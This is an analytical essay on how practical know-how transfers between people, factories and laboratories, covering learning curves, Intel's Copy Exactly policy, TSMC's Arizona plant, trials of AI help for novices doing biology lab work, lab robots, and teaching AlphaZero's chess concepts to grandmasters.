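Inheriting half of the experience is worth nearly as much as inheriting all of it. If a plant inherits the experience of making 50 units rather than 100, its first unit costs 28 per cent of what it would with no inherited experience, rather than 23 per cent. On these assumptions, an imperfect transfer still avoids most of the expensive early mistakes.

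Real plants depart from the formula in several ways. Jovanovic (1995) notes that gains from experience range from a few percentage points in some individual tasks to tenfold in group work such as assembling airframes. He also warns that much of what looks like learning by doing comes from deliberate and costly investment. A new plant typically gets extra engineers and training in its first months, so a rival that relied on experience alone would see its costs fall less than it expected.

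Experience can also fade. The simple formula implies that unit cost can only fall as a firm makes more, but *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, found data that contradict this. A model in which past experience gradually loses its value fitted the data much better. Only some of a firm's experience with one generation of an aircraft carried over to the next. The table shows what a plant's next unit would cost if an idle year reduced its effective experience from 100 units to 50.

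The curve also measures experience in units built rather than months. A factory that makes ten units a day gains 100 units of experience in two working weeks, while a programme that builds one a year would need 100 years. Making attempts faster or cheaper therefore shortens the delay, even if people learn no more from each attempt.

### A second shift at a car plant

None of this shows where a plant's experience is stored. If it lies in the workers' own knowledge and skill, a new workforce should have to start near the top of the curve, however good its equipment. Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson checked this at a major car maker's assembly plant, using detailed records of the hundreds of processes along its production line.

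The plant began making new models with one shift and added a second after the first had gone through most of its early learning. The second shift started near the level the first had reached by then. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, concluded that most of the knowledge had not stayed with the workers, although they had been important in producing it. A worker might notice that a door panel kept going on crooked. Once engineers had changed the fixture that held the panel, the next person at that station would fit it correctly without having heard of the problem.

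This is the strongest evidence against the idea that know-how stays with the people who acquired it. The newcomers did the same job as the experienced workers and did it about as well, which is much harder to reconcile with Polanyi's picture of a master and apprentice than the bread-making machine is. It also explains how factories with high staff turnover can still improve along the learning curve.

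But the second shift joined a plant that was already running. It used the same machines in the same places, somebody had already corrected their faults, and it could ask the first shift when something went wrong. Putting up a similar building in another country would not reproduce those corrections unless somebody had recorded or copied them. Engineers have also spent decades making assembly-line jobs easy to learn, help that the nuclear weapons designers who spoke of needing five or ten years to learn judgement did not have.

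The study shows that unwritten know-how can outlast the people who had it when it is built into the equipment. A bracket that someone moved two centimetres to the left keeps working after everyone has forgotten why it was moved. If a plant loses its equipment as well as its staff, as happened with Fogbank, the know-how stored in both is lost.

### Copying without knowing what matters

In the 1990s the chip maker Intel adopted a method for moving this kind of know-how. Making a chip takes a long series of steps, many with very fine tolerances, and a change in one step can affect many others. The usual measure of success is yield, the share of chips that work. When Intel moved its earlier processes from a development line to a factory, engineers made improvements, bought newer machines or adapted the process to the factory's existing practices. As chips became more intricate, these changes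 caused problems. In one generation a reliability problem delayed a new factory and a new product by three months, and yields took about a year to catch up.

It was often very hard to find out why factories got different results. Barometric pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water had come to affect the results, and the length of a cooling hose once had a catastrophic effect. The search is harder when differences act in combination. A factory that differs from the original in 5 ways has 10 pairs of differences that might interact, and one that differs in 50 ways has 1,225.

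With its "Copy Exactly!" policy, Intel stopped deciding which differences between factories mattered. Engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them, unless copying was physically impossible or a change brought an overwhelming advantage. An engineer who proposed a pump with fewer bends in its vacuum line, arguing that the pressure would be the same, was turned down. The pressure might be the same under ideal conditions but differ when the pump was old or the weather changed.

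They then compared the new line with the old one at four levels. First they matched the physical inputs, such as gas flows, temperatures and pressures. Then they matched the results of each step, such as film thickness, followed by the behaviour of small test structures and finally the finished chips. If something didn't match, they had to find the cause. They were not allowed to compensate by adjusting something else, because the adjustment might upset a property that nobody was measuring. They had to make any later improvement in all the factories at the same time.

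The first two factories to use the method matched the yields of the development line. During one of these transfers, a subtle fault appeared in the chips' metal wiring. Engineers traced it to a typing error in a process recipe within a week because there were so few differences to check. By the late 1990s, Intel expected a new factory to match the original's yield from its first trial wafer (a wafer is the disc of silicon on which chips are made). These are Intel's own results, and the company also changed its organisation and training while adopting the method, so copying may not fully explain them.

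Copy Exactly is a remedy for causal ambiguity because it lets a company transfer knowledge that nobody has recognised, as with the short lead in Collins's example. Similarly, in a study of 122 transfers of other sorts of practice within firms, adapting a practice to its new surroundings made cross-border transfers harder, although the researchers had expected it to make them easier.

The scientist had trouble building a second copy of his own laser even with a working original to look at. Intel could also buy the same machines from the same suppliers, compare the two lines at every stage, and have engineers from each site inspect the other. The method is expensive and requires a working original. Intel itself advised against using it while a process was still under development. A group trying to apply an insight for the first time has nothing to copy, and the best it can do is keep a careful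 record of its first success so that the second is easier.

### TSMC in Arizona

In May 2020, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading maker of advanced chips, announced a factory in Arizona that was to start production in 2024. In July 2023 its then chairman, Mark Liu, postponed production to 2025. He said there were not enough workers with the skills to install the equipment, and that TSMC would send experienced technicians from Taiwan to help.

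The factory began volume production in the last quarter of 2024. In January 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that the factory's yield was comparable to yields at the company's factories in Taiwan. According to Rick Cassidy, who ran TSMC's American business, the yield during trial production a few months earlier had been about four percentage points higher than at similar factories in Taiwan.

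The delay arose while contractors were still building and fitting out the factory. If missing process know-how had been the main cause, the factory would probably have opened and then produced bad chips for a long time. Wei complained in January 2025 that every step had needed a permit and that the work had taken at least twice as long as in Taiwan. TSMC also had a dispute with Arizona's building unions over the workers it wanted to bring in. Permits and labour disputes would have delayed the factory just as much even if every engineer in Arizona had already known the process perfectly.

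The shortage of installers is harder to classify because it involved both labour supply and know-how. People with the right skills existed, and TSMC could fly them in. But they were valuable because they had installed such equipment before, and local electricians and pipefitters, though skilled in their own trades, had not. Some of the delay therefore came from a lack of know-how about building a chip factory rather than about making chips.

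The good yields depended on training people as well as on documents. TSMC sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to train in Taiwan, many of them for a year or more, and in 2024 about half of its roughly 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. The training took place while the factory was being built, so it added little or nothing to the schedule. Transferring the process know-how still took a large number of people more than a year, which can't be seen from the project's dates alone.

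The case was favourable in other respects, because TSMC had already been making the same generation of chips in Taiwan and owned both the factories involved. Yields are commercially sensitive, so outsiders have mostly had to rely on what the company says about them. The second Arizona factory will give another indication of how long the later stages take. In January 2026 Wei said that its building was complete, that TSMC would install equipment during the year, and that he expected volume production in the second half of 2027. On that schedule, well over a year will pass between completing the building and producing chips in volume, even though TSMC has done this many times and can send its own people to help.

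## Replacing personal contact with written protocols, AI assistants and robots

TSMC moved its process to Arizona largely by moving people. Most laboratories that want to use a new technique can't afford to do that, so it matters how much of the know-how could reach them through fuller instructions, an AI system that answers questions during the work, or a machine that does the work itself.

### Whether it pays to write know-how down

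The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray complained in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) that their colleagues called knowledge tacit whenever they couldn't find it in a document. They thought most of this knowledge was only uncodified, meaning that people could write it down but hadn't because the work would cost more than it was worth to them. They allowed that some knowledge might be impossible to put into words, but thought it of little interest to social scientists.

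They also explained why knowledge can look more tacit than it is. They used the term "codebook" for the shared vocabulary, models and reference works that specialists need to write and read their group's documents. Once specialists have learned the codebook, they stop consulting it and rarely mention it. A visitor who sees them working without instructions may conclude that none exist, even though the specialists all read them in a textbook years earlier.

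Their point about cost can be written as an inequality. If a manual costs M to write and saves s for each of the N groups that use it, writing it is worthwhile only when

N × s > M

A manual that takes a year to write and saves each group two months saves time overall only if more than six groups use it. Collins's laser study included only seven British laboratories, so a manual like that would barely have saved time overall in Britain. The source laboratory would also have had to write it, and the time saved would have gone to its rivals.

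In *Why All This Fuss about Codified and Tacit Knowledge?* (2002), Björn Johnson, Edward Lorenz and Bengt-Åke Lundvall distinguished knowledge of facts and scientific laws, which people can often write down fairly completely, from know-how, which they thought people could codify only in part. They argued that a written version of a skill is not equivalent to the skill, and that a reader needs some tacit knowledge to use the written version.

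AI has made this disagreement easier to test, because it can write some instructions very quickly. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), models can produce a detailed laboratory protocol, adapted to what the reader already knows, in seconds, while a human expert takes several hours. If the effort of writing instructions were the main obstacle, novices with such a model should now learn techniques much more easily. They might still fail if the model's training data lacked the details that matter, or if no text could give them the skill. Biology offers the best evidence, because researchers there have tried both to repeat experiments from papers and to train novices with AI.

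### What published papers leave out

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. Its staff planned to write a full protocol for each experiment and have outside experts review it before work began. Timothy Errington and colleagues reported in *Challenges for Assessing Replicability in Preclinical Cancer Biology* (2021) that they could not design any of the experiments from the paper alone. They wrote to the original scientists, who were very or extremely helpful for 41 per cent of the experiments and gave no help, or did not reply, for 32 per cent. The project eventually repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers.

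Cowan, David and Foray could claim much of this as support, because a helpful scientist could supply many of the missing details by email, so those details were never deeply tacit. But 67 per cent of the reviewed protocols needed changes after the work had begun, even though they were written to leave nothing out.

The results of the repeated experiments are harder to use as evidence about know-how. The median effect was 85 per cent smaller than in the original experiments. Missing know-how could explain some of the shortfall, but the original results may also have been exaggerated or wrong, and visiting the original laboratory would not have corrected that.

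*Sorting Out the FACS* (Hines et al., 2014) describes two laboratories, one in California and one in Massachusetts, that were studying cells from human breast tissue with a machine that sorts cells by fluorescent labels. Each laboratory's cell profiles were consistent, but neither could reproduce the other's. They spent more than a year looking for the reason. When researchers from the two laboratories worked side by side on the same tissue, they noticed that one laboratory stirred it vigorously to break it up, while the other rocked it gently for longer.

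Both groups were expert and wanted to agree, so secrecy and poor training can't explain the year-long delay. The missing detail takes half a sentence to write down, but neither group had any reason to think it mattered. This makes it a pure case of what Collins called mismatched salience. A longer protocol would have helped only if its writer had happened to mention the stirring. A film of each laboratory at work might have revealed the difference much sooner.

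Smaller adjustments of this kind are a normal part of laboratory work. Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, from a company that sells laboratory software, describes scientists starting from a published protocol and getting it to work by repeated trial and error, as they adapt it to different instruments and to the materials they already have. (A "wet lab" is a laboratory where people handle chemicals or living material.)

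### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers use the term "uplift" for the improvement in people's performance from using an AI assistant. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the largest trial of uplift in laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions trying to learn five molecular biology techniques. They were randomly assigned to two groups, one that could use only the internet and one that could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

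The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial because of worries about biological weapons. Together, the techniques resemble those needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, although the participants worked with a virus that cannot reproduce on its own. The design also suits the question of personal contact, because nobody taught the participants anything apart from safety training and four hours on how to use AI. They had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. They were given goals but no protocols, and the researchers blocked email, messaging and posting on forums. Assessors who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it was good enough.

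| Task | Succeeded with AI and the internet | Succeeded with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring very small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture: keeping human cells alive and multiplying | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning: assembling pieces of DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 10% | 7% |
| Cell culture, cloning and virus production together | 5.2% | 6.6% |

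The last row shows the main measure, on which only four of the 77 people in the AI group and five of the 76 in the other group succeeded. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. They calculated that, with rates as low as those observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

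The clearest difference was in cell culture, where the AI group finished about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. The difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), even on a one-sided test, which makes significance easier to reach because it checks only for a benefit from AI. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (80 per cent with AI against 63 per cent without) and passed the threshold.

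Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group did better on every step except the last step of cloning. These results are not independent evidence, however, because anyone who completed a late step had already completed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

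Because so few people had finished, the researchers also pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably gave novices some help, mostly in getting started and getting further. A large effect is unlikely, and no effect remains possible.

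The internet group's results in cell culture bear on the second premise of the argument about delay, that some know-how comes only from practice or from people who have it. In this group of novices, 55 per cent succeeded within eight weeks with neither a mentor nor AI. The researchers had expected the task to be difficult because people usually learn from a mentor how to keep cells free of contamination and judge their health by eye. The novices' success shows that personal contact isn't necessary for this skill, though practice may be. No group in the trial had a teacher, so we can't tell how much time one would have saved.

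Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique and the look of healthy cells better from a demonstration than from text. A video also provides limited contact with a practitioner. It can show how someone holds a flask, including details they never thought to mention, but the viewer can't ask about them and the practitioner can't see the viewer's mistakes. The internet group's success is therefore poor evidence that text can replace a visit, but it does suggest that a demonstration doesn't have to be in person.

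### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

The figures in the original analysis make it look as though the AI group knew what to do but lacked the manual skill to do it. In the cloning task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection, which they could do entirely at a computer, and then assemble them at the bench. Of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials, 56 asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, which would mean that nearly four-fifths of those with the right materials failed at the bench.

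For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and their team from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that many people had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and four more used a wrong method, so they would have failed however skilled they were. Of the remaining 29, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded.

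If all 60 had used the right DNA and the right method and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Still, much of what looked like a lack of manual skill was a lack of explicit knowledge. The models' advice was often wrong, and novices didn't know enough to notice.

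This makes the trial a poor guide to what newer models can do. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. To the extent that bad advice caused the failures, a better model should help, and the trial is weaker evidence of a barrier that only practice can remove. But 17 of the 29 people who had the right DNA and method still failed, and better advice would have helped them only if it improved their work at the bench.

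Some of the remaining skills take longer to acquire than others. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) estimates how long novices need, based on about sixty years of laboratory experience among SecureBio's scientists.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order, on time and without missing steps | Weeks to months |
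| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

These are estimates from experience, not measurements, though the cell culture result fits the first rows quite well. Jia and colleagues also point to the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in one year and to the thousands of students, some still at school, who enter an international competition in engineering living things. These people have clearly acquired the basic skills, but nearly all of them had teachers. Jia and colleagues warn that lack of experience is a weak defence against biological weapons, because they think the simplest route to them needs only basic skills. Someone trying to make an entirely new technique work is in a different position, because it will often fail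 in ways that nobody has documented.

### Other trials, and what forecasters expected

A smaller trial at Los Alamos gave a more favourable impression of AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no experience of such work to get bacteria to produce a particular protein, which takes about three days. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, chance alone would put at least three of the four successes in the AI group about one time in four.

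After a second attempt, the total was four in the AI group and either two or three in the other group, as the paper gives inconsistent figures. An expert gave brief guidance to anybody who got stuck, so the trial doesn't show what novices can do unaided. Romero-Severson and colleagues called it a pilot and thought its observations of how people used the AI were more valuable than its success rates.

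When no laboratory work is involved, the benefit of AI is much larger. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have made the novices look better by comparison. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices were discarding or failing to obtain some of the models' good answers.

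The AI Security Institute found a similar benefit for written plans. With AI, non-experts had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises the probability of success by a smaller factor. If 20 per cent succeeded without AI, to use an invented figure, 54 per cent would succeed with it, a rate 2.7 times as high. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported the result as "almost five times more likely", which would be roughly right only if success without AI were very rare.

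Transformer also reported that the institute found novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. Without the number who succeeded, or results for people who had no model, this finding can't be compared with the larger trial, in which some novices succeeded with or without one. AISI has said it hopes to publish more of its laboratory results.

Skill on paper evidently predicts results at the bench poorly, and people who knew both the models and the work overestimated the results too. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many of the 153 novices would complete the three core tasks. The median forecast was 12 per cent for novices with the internet alone and 27 per cent for those with AI. Forecasters with a record of accuracy came closest, at 8 and 16 per cent, while virologists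 were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent.

Perhaps the virologists had forgotten how much they once had to learn, as one would expect from Polanyi's account of skill. They may also have been thinking of students with supervisors. There were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence.

After learning the result, the forecasters expected 7 per cent of an AI group to succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure came from bad advice, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. Nobody seems to have published a repeat yet. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's authors wrote that it had cost $1.9 million and taken four people more than a year, and that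 four new leading models appeared while it ran. Trials like this will therefore usually describe models that most people have stopped using.

There also seems to be no published randomised trial of AI help for trained scientists at the bench, although they are the people most likely to act on a new insight. They might gain more than novices did, because they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, or less, because they already know much of what they could learn from a model. According to the METR post, such trials will probably be considerably harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

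The evidence about trained scientists so far is mostly self-reported. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. R&D World reported a survey of 300 industry leaders in the spring of 2026, in which 54 per cent saw AI delivering value in regulatory documents and 1 per cent in the wet lab. The published percentages add up to less than 100, so respondents may have been choosing a single area. If so, the 1 per cent shows only that hardly anyone put the laboratory first, and more may have found AI useful there.

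### Pictures, videos and what to look at

A novice who types questions has to know what to ask. A system that watches the bench through a camera might avoid this problem, because it could point out things the novice had not noticed, much as Checkhov did for the Glasgow group. Such coaching goes further than strict microscope AI, in which the model itself never acts.

The first attempts to guide lab work with video, speech and pictures were discouraging. The Los Alamos researchers originally gave people a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, but people found it distracting and mostly used text instead. ChatGPT also gave instructions to press red buttons on equipment that had none. In the larger trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and those who uploaded more pictures were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Hong and colleagues think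 better interfaces might help, including augmented reality, which displays instructions over a person's view of the bench.

Models have since become better at judging what they see. *LabOPBench* (2026) reports a test of 100 questions about making organic compounds, with laboratory pictures as evidence. Undergraduates averaged 31 per cent and people with doctoral-level training 46 per cent. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have already replaced, scored about 44 per cent. All eight models scored 13 to 24 percentage points lower when the researchers swapped the pictures for ones that didn't match the questions, so they were using the pictures. But the test supplied both the pictures and the questions, so it didn't measure whether a model can notice what needs questioning during an experiment, as someone working at a bench must.

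The popularity of YouTube suggests another use of AI: generating demonstrations of procedures that nobody has filmed. *LabInstruct* (2026) compares systems that generate instructional videos of laboratory work and finds that none is best across all the operations tested. Generated videos also lack the main advantage of filming a skilled person, which is that the film can include details nobody knew mattered, such as the way the two laboratories treated their breast tissue. A generated video can only show what the system has learned such work looks like.

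Knowing what deserves attention is also hard for AI agents when they plan experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 real decisions from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent received the evidence the scientists had at the time and had to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

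That closely resembles Ryle's chess player, who could recite every maxim without seeing which one fitted the position. The scoring may be somewhat harsh, because the criteria come from what the laboratory decided, and another choice might have been just as good. The test also comes from a company that works on this problem. But *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests models on correcting and adapting real procedures, had similar results. The models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from evidence and worse at tasks that seemed to need an expert's sense of the most likely explanation or the best approach.

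In these tests, people had already done the experiments and selected the evidence. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 routine tasks that use raw data instead, because ordinary laboratory work includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Someone still has to produce the data before an agent can interpret it.

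### Protocols that a model improves

An AI system might find a procedure that works by trying many, without learning what practitioners know. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, that used GPT-5 to improve a standard method for joining pieces of DNA and getting them into bacteria. For the joining step, the model proposed eight to ten variants in each of five rounds. Scientists tried them, and the model used the results to propose the next set. The final procedure produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard method from the same amount of DNA.

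This loop produced the smaller part of the gain, a joining step 2.6 times as efficient as the original. A simple change in how people handled the bacterial cells gave a 36-fold improvement, and it came from a single batch of 13 suggestions that the model made without seeing any results. Practitioners generally avoid handling the cells this way because they think of them as fragile, but the cells survived it well. An apprentice would presumably have learned the same caution, since experienced people can pass on mistaken habits along with real skill. A newcomer without those habits sometimes has an advantage.

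Trained scientists still did all the bench work for these results. They carried out each reaction, counted the bacterial colonies, uploaded the data and postponed proposals for which the laboratory lacked materials. The project therefore doesn't show that a model's instructions would be enough for people without their training. When the scientists retested the eight best reactions, many showed smaller effects than before. OpenAI thought one group of variants was particularly sensitive to small differences in the condition of the cells and the handling of the DNA, which the written procedure evidently did not control.

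The project suited this approach because a round took only a day or two and success was easy to count. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate solution at once and at almost no cost. Biological tests are slow and expensive, and each answers only part of the question. Laboratories have confirmed several findings produced by AI systems, but Zitnik thinks the evidence for a full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal. She proposes that AI continually review hypotheses against the results while scientists choose which experiments to pursue.

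### Robots at the bench

A robot that did the bench work would remove the need for human hands. For the same project, Red Queen Bio and a company called Robot on Rails built one that took a procedure in plain English and carried it out. An early improved version of the procedure did 2.39 times as well as the standard one when people carried it out, and 2.13 times as well when the robot did, so the robot's results also showed which procedure was better. But the robot got only about a tenth as many colonies as people did. OpenAI suggested that the robot needed better control of liquids and temperature, and that it had not reproduced "the nuances of manual cell handling techniques".

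A robot that loses nine-tenths of the yield every time can still compare procedures, and it can do so at night. It would be much less useful to someone who needed the product, or whose experiment was so difficult that a tenth of the usual yield was practically nothing.

Some laboratories already run series of experiments automatically, with software choosing each experiment based on the results of the last. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, reports only "early shoots" of systems that also come up with the hypotheses. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, concludes that the successes so far come from limited set-ups. For example, ChemCrow, a language model with 18 chemistry tools, planned and carried out selected syntheses, but within a workflow that experts had designed. The review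 also describes an AI assistant for operating a type of microscope, whose skill at answering questions about the field did not reliably carry over to laboratory work. The novices showed the same gap, and since it also appears in an AI assistant, their lack of manual skill can't fully explain it.

Automated laboratories can run entire experimental campaigns, but *LabApprentice* (November 2026) explains that people must still program the procedures in advance and adapt the programs to each new target, container and bench layout, which accounts for much of the human work. In one project, developing and debugging a workflow for a mobile robot that used ordinary laboratory instruments took more than a year. As with the bread-making machine, the know-how of the people who set up the equipment replaces that of a skilled worker.

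*LabApprentice* proposes to reduce this work by letting an AI agent write and correct the robot's programs, and by using the laboratory's own instruments to check each step as it happens. The types of operation in its five test tasks make up 55 to 63 per cent of the operations in three large collections of laboratory protocols. Such a robot could presumably run a much smaller share of complete procedures, because a single unfamiliar operation would require a person.

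Once a robot's program works, another laboratory can copy it more easily than a person's manual skill, because the program is explicit. Languages already exist for describing chemical procedures in a form that different robots can follow. But the second laboratory's robot must be able to perform every operation, and its bench must be similar enough for the program to work there. Intel ensured this similarity by making its factories nearly identical, whereas most laboratories differ greatly from one another.

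## Insight with no practitioner behind it: concepts read out of trained models

In each of the historical cases, somebody already had the technique working. Origin had a laser, the Moscow group had measured its crystals, and Intel had a development line that its engineers could copy. The third premise of the argument about delay is that when an insight is read out of a trained model, nobody has yet made the technique work. Suppose a model predicts that a certain alloy will be unusually strong. The prediction doesn't come from experience of casting metal, and nobody has cast this alloy, so people who want it have no source laboratory to visit. They may have to work out how to make it by trial and error, with even less information than the weapons programmes that had to reinvent what their documents left out.

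People who take a concept from a trained model would also lack the reassurance a source laboratory gives. The Glasgow physicists kept working through months of low readings because people they trusted had seen high ones. If people act on a model's prediction and fail, they can't easily tell whether they lack the skill or the prediction is wrong.

People can face two obstacles in using what a model has learned. First, the model may not output an explanation, so somebody has to extract the idea from its internal numbers. Second, once people have the idea, they may still be unable to do what it suggests. Better interpretability tools help with extraction, but they don't give people practice in applying the idea.

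### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. It produces moves and estimates of who is winning, but doesn't explain them. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that its network encodes many human chess concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that the program uses and people don't, then tried to teach them to four of the best players in the world.

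They represented each concept, a unit of what the model has learned, as a direction in the model's internal activations called a concept vector. For any board position, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, z. Multiplying each number by the matching entry of the concept vector, v, and adding the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the position shows the concept.

To find the vectors, they used the program's own search. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many continuations and settles on one. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept lay behind the choice, and looked for the simplest vector that scored the chosen line above a rejected one at every step t:

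minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺(t) > v·z⁻(t) for every t

Here z⁺ comes from the chosen line and z⁻ from the rejected one. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. For plans meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers also compared the chosen line with rejected lines that branched off later, which made it less likely that one vector would mix several concepts. They used positions where two AlphaZero versions of slightly different strength preferred different moves, because such positions probably require ideas that the program learned late.

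Many of the vectors stood for familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They first checked whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained this student on some of these positions and tested it on others. It learned much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

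They then checked novelty by reconstructing each remaining vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Fewer than 2 per cent of the original concepts survived both stages.

The concepts were still only vectors, with no names or descriptions, so Schut and colleagues taught them through puzzles. Each grandmaster, a current or former world champion, first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

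| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's play | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the fourth player's final score as 44 per cent, which would be 7 of 16.

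One puzzle illustrates what they had to learn. The grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then brings it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the black king just enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and still stand better. Without the advance, White would be lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two afterwards.

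Schut and colleagues tried to put this concept into words, suggesting that it uses the opponent's weaknesses to pursue long-term aims, often while improving the placement of one's own pieces. Most chess players would agree with that advice, but it would do little to help them find the bishop move. The examples conveyed something that the description did not, much as Polanyi would have expected. The players learned to find some of the moves, but people still could not adequately express the concept in words.

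### How much the grandmasters learned

All four players improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because gains and losses this varied imply at least 0.3. The improvement is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

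A more serious problem is that the study had no control group. Schut and colleagues compared the concept puzzles with random positions when they taught the student network, but not when they taught the grandmasters. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves because AlphaZero's answers were often strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for unobvious moves routinely. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and each of the two tests had only four per concept, too few for random allocation to even out the differences reliably.

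In their comments, some players mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one, which the 2023 version discusses as overthinking. The scores count these answers as failures. The players may have known more than their scores suggest, but considering the right move doesn't help a player who then rejects it. Ryle's chess player similarly had the right maxim available and failed to use it at the right moment.

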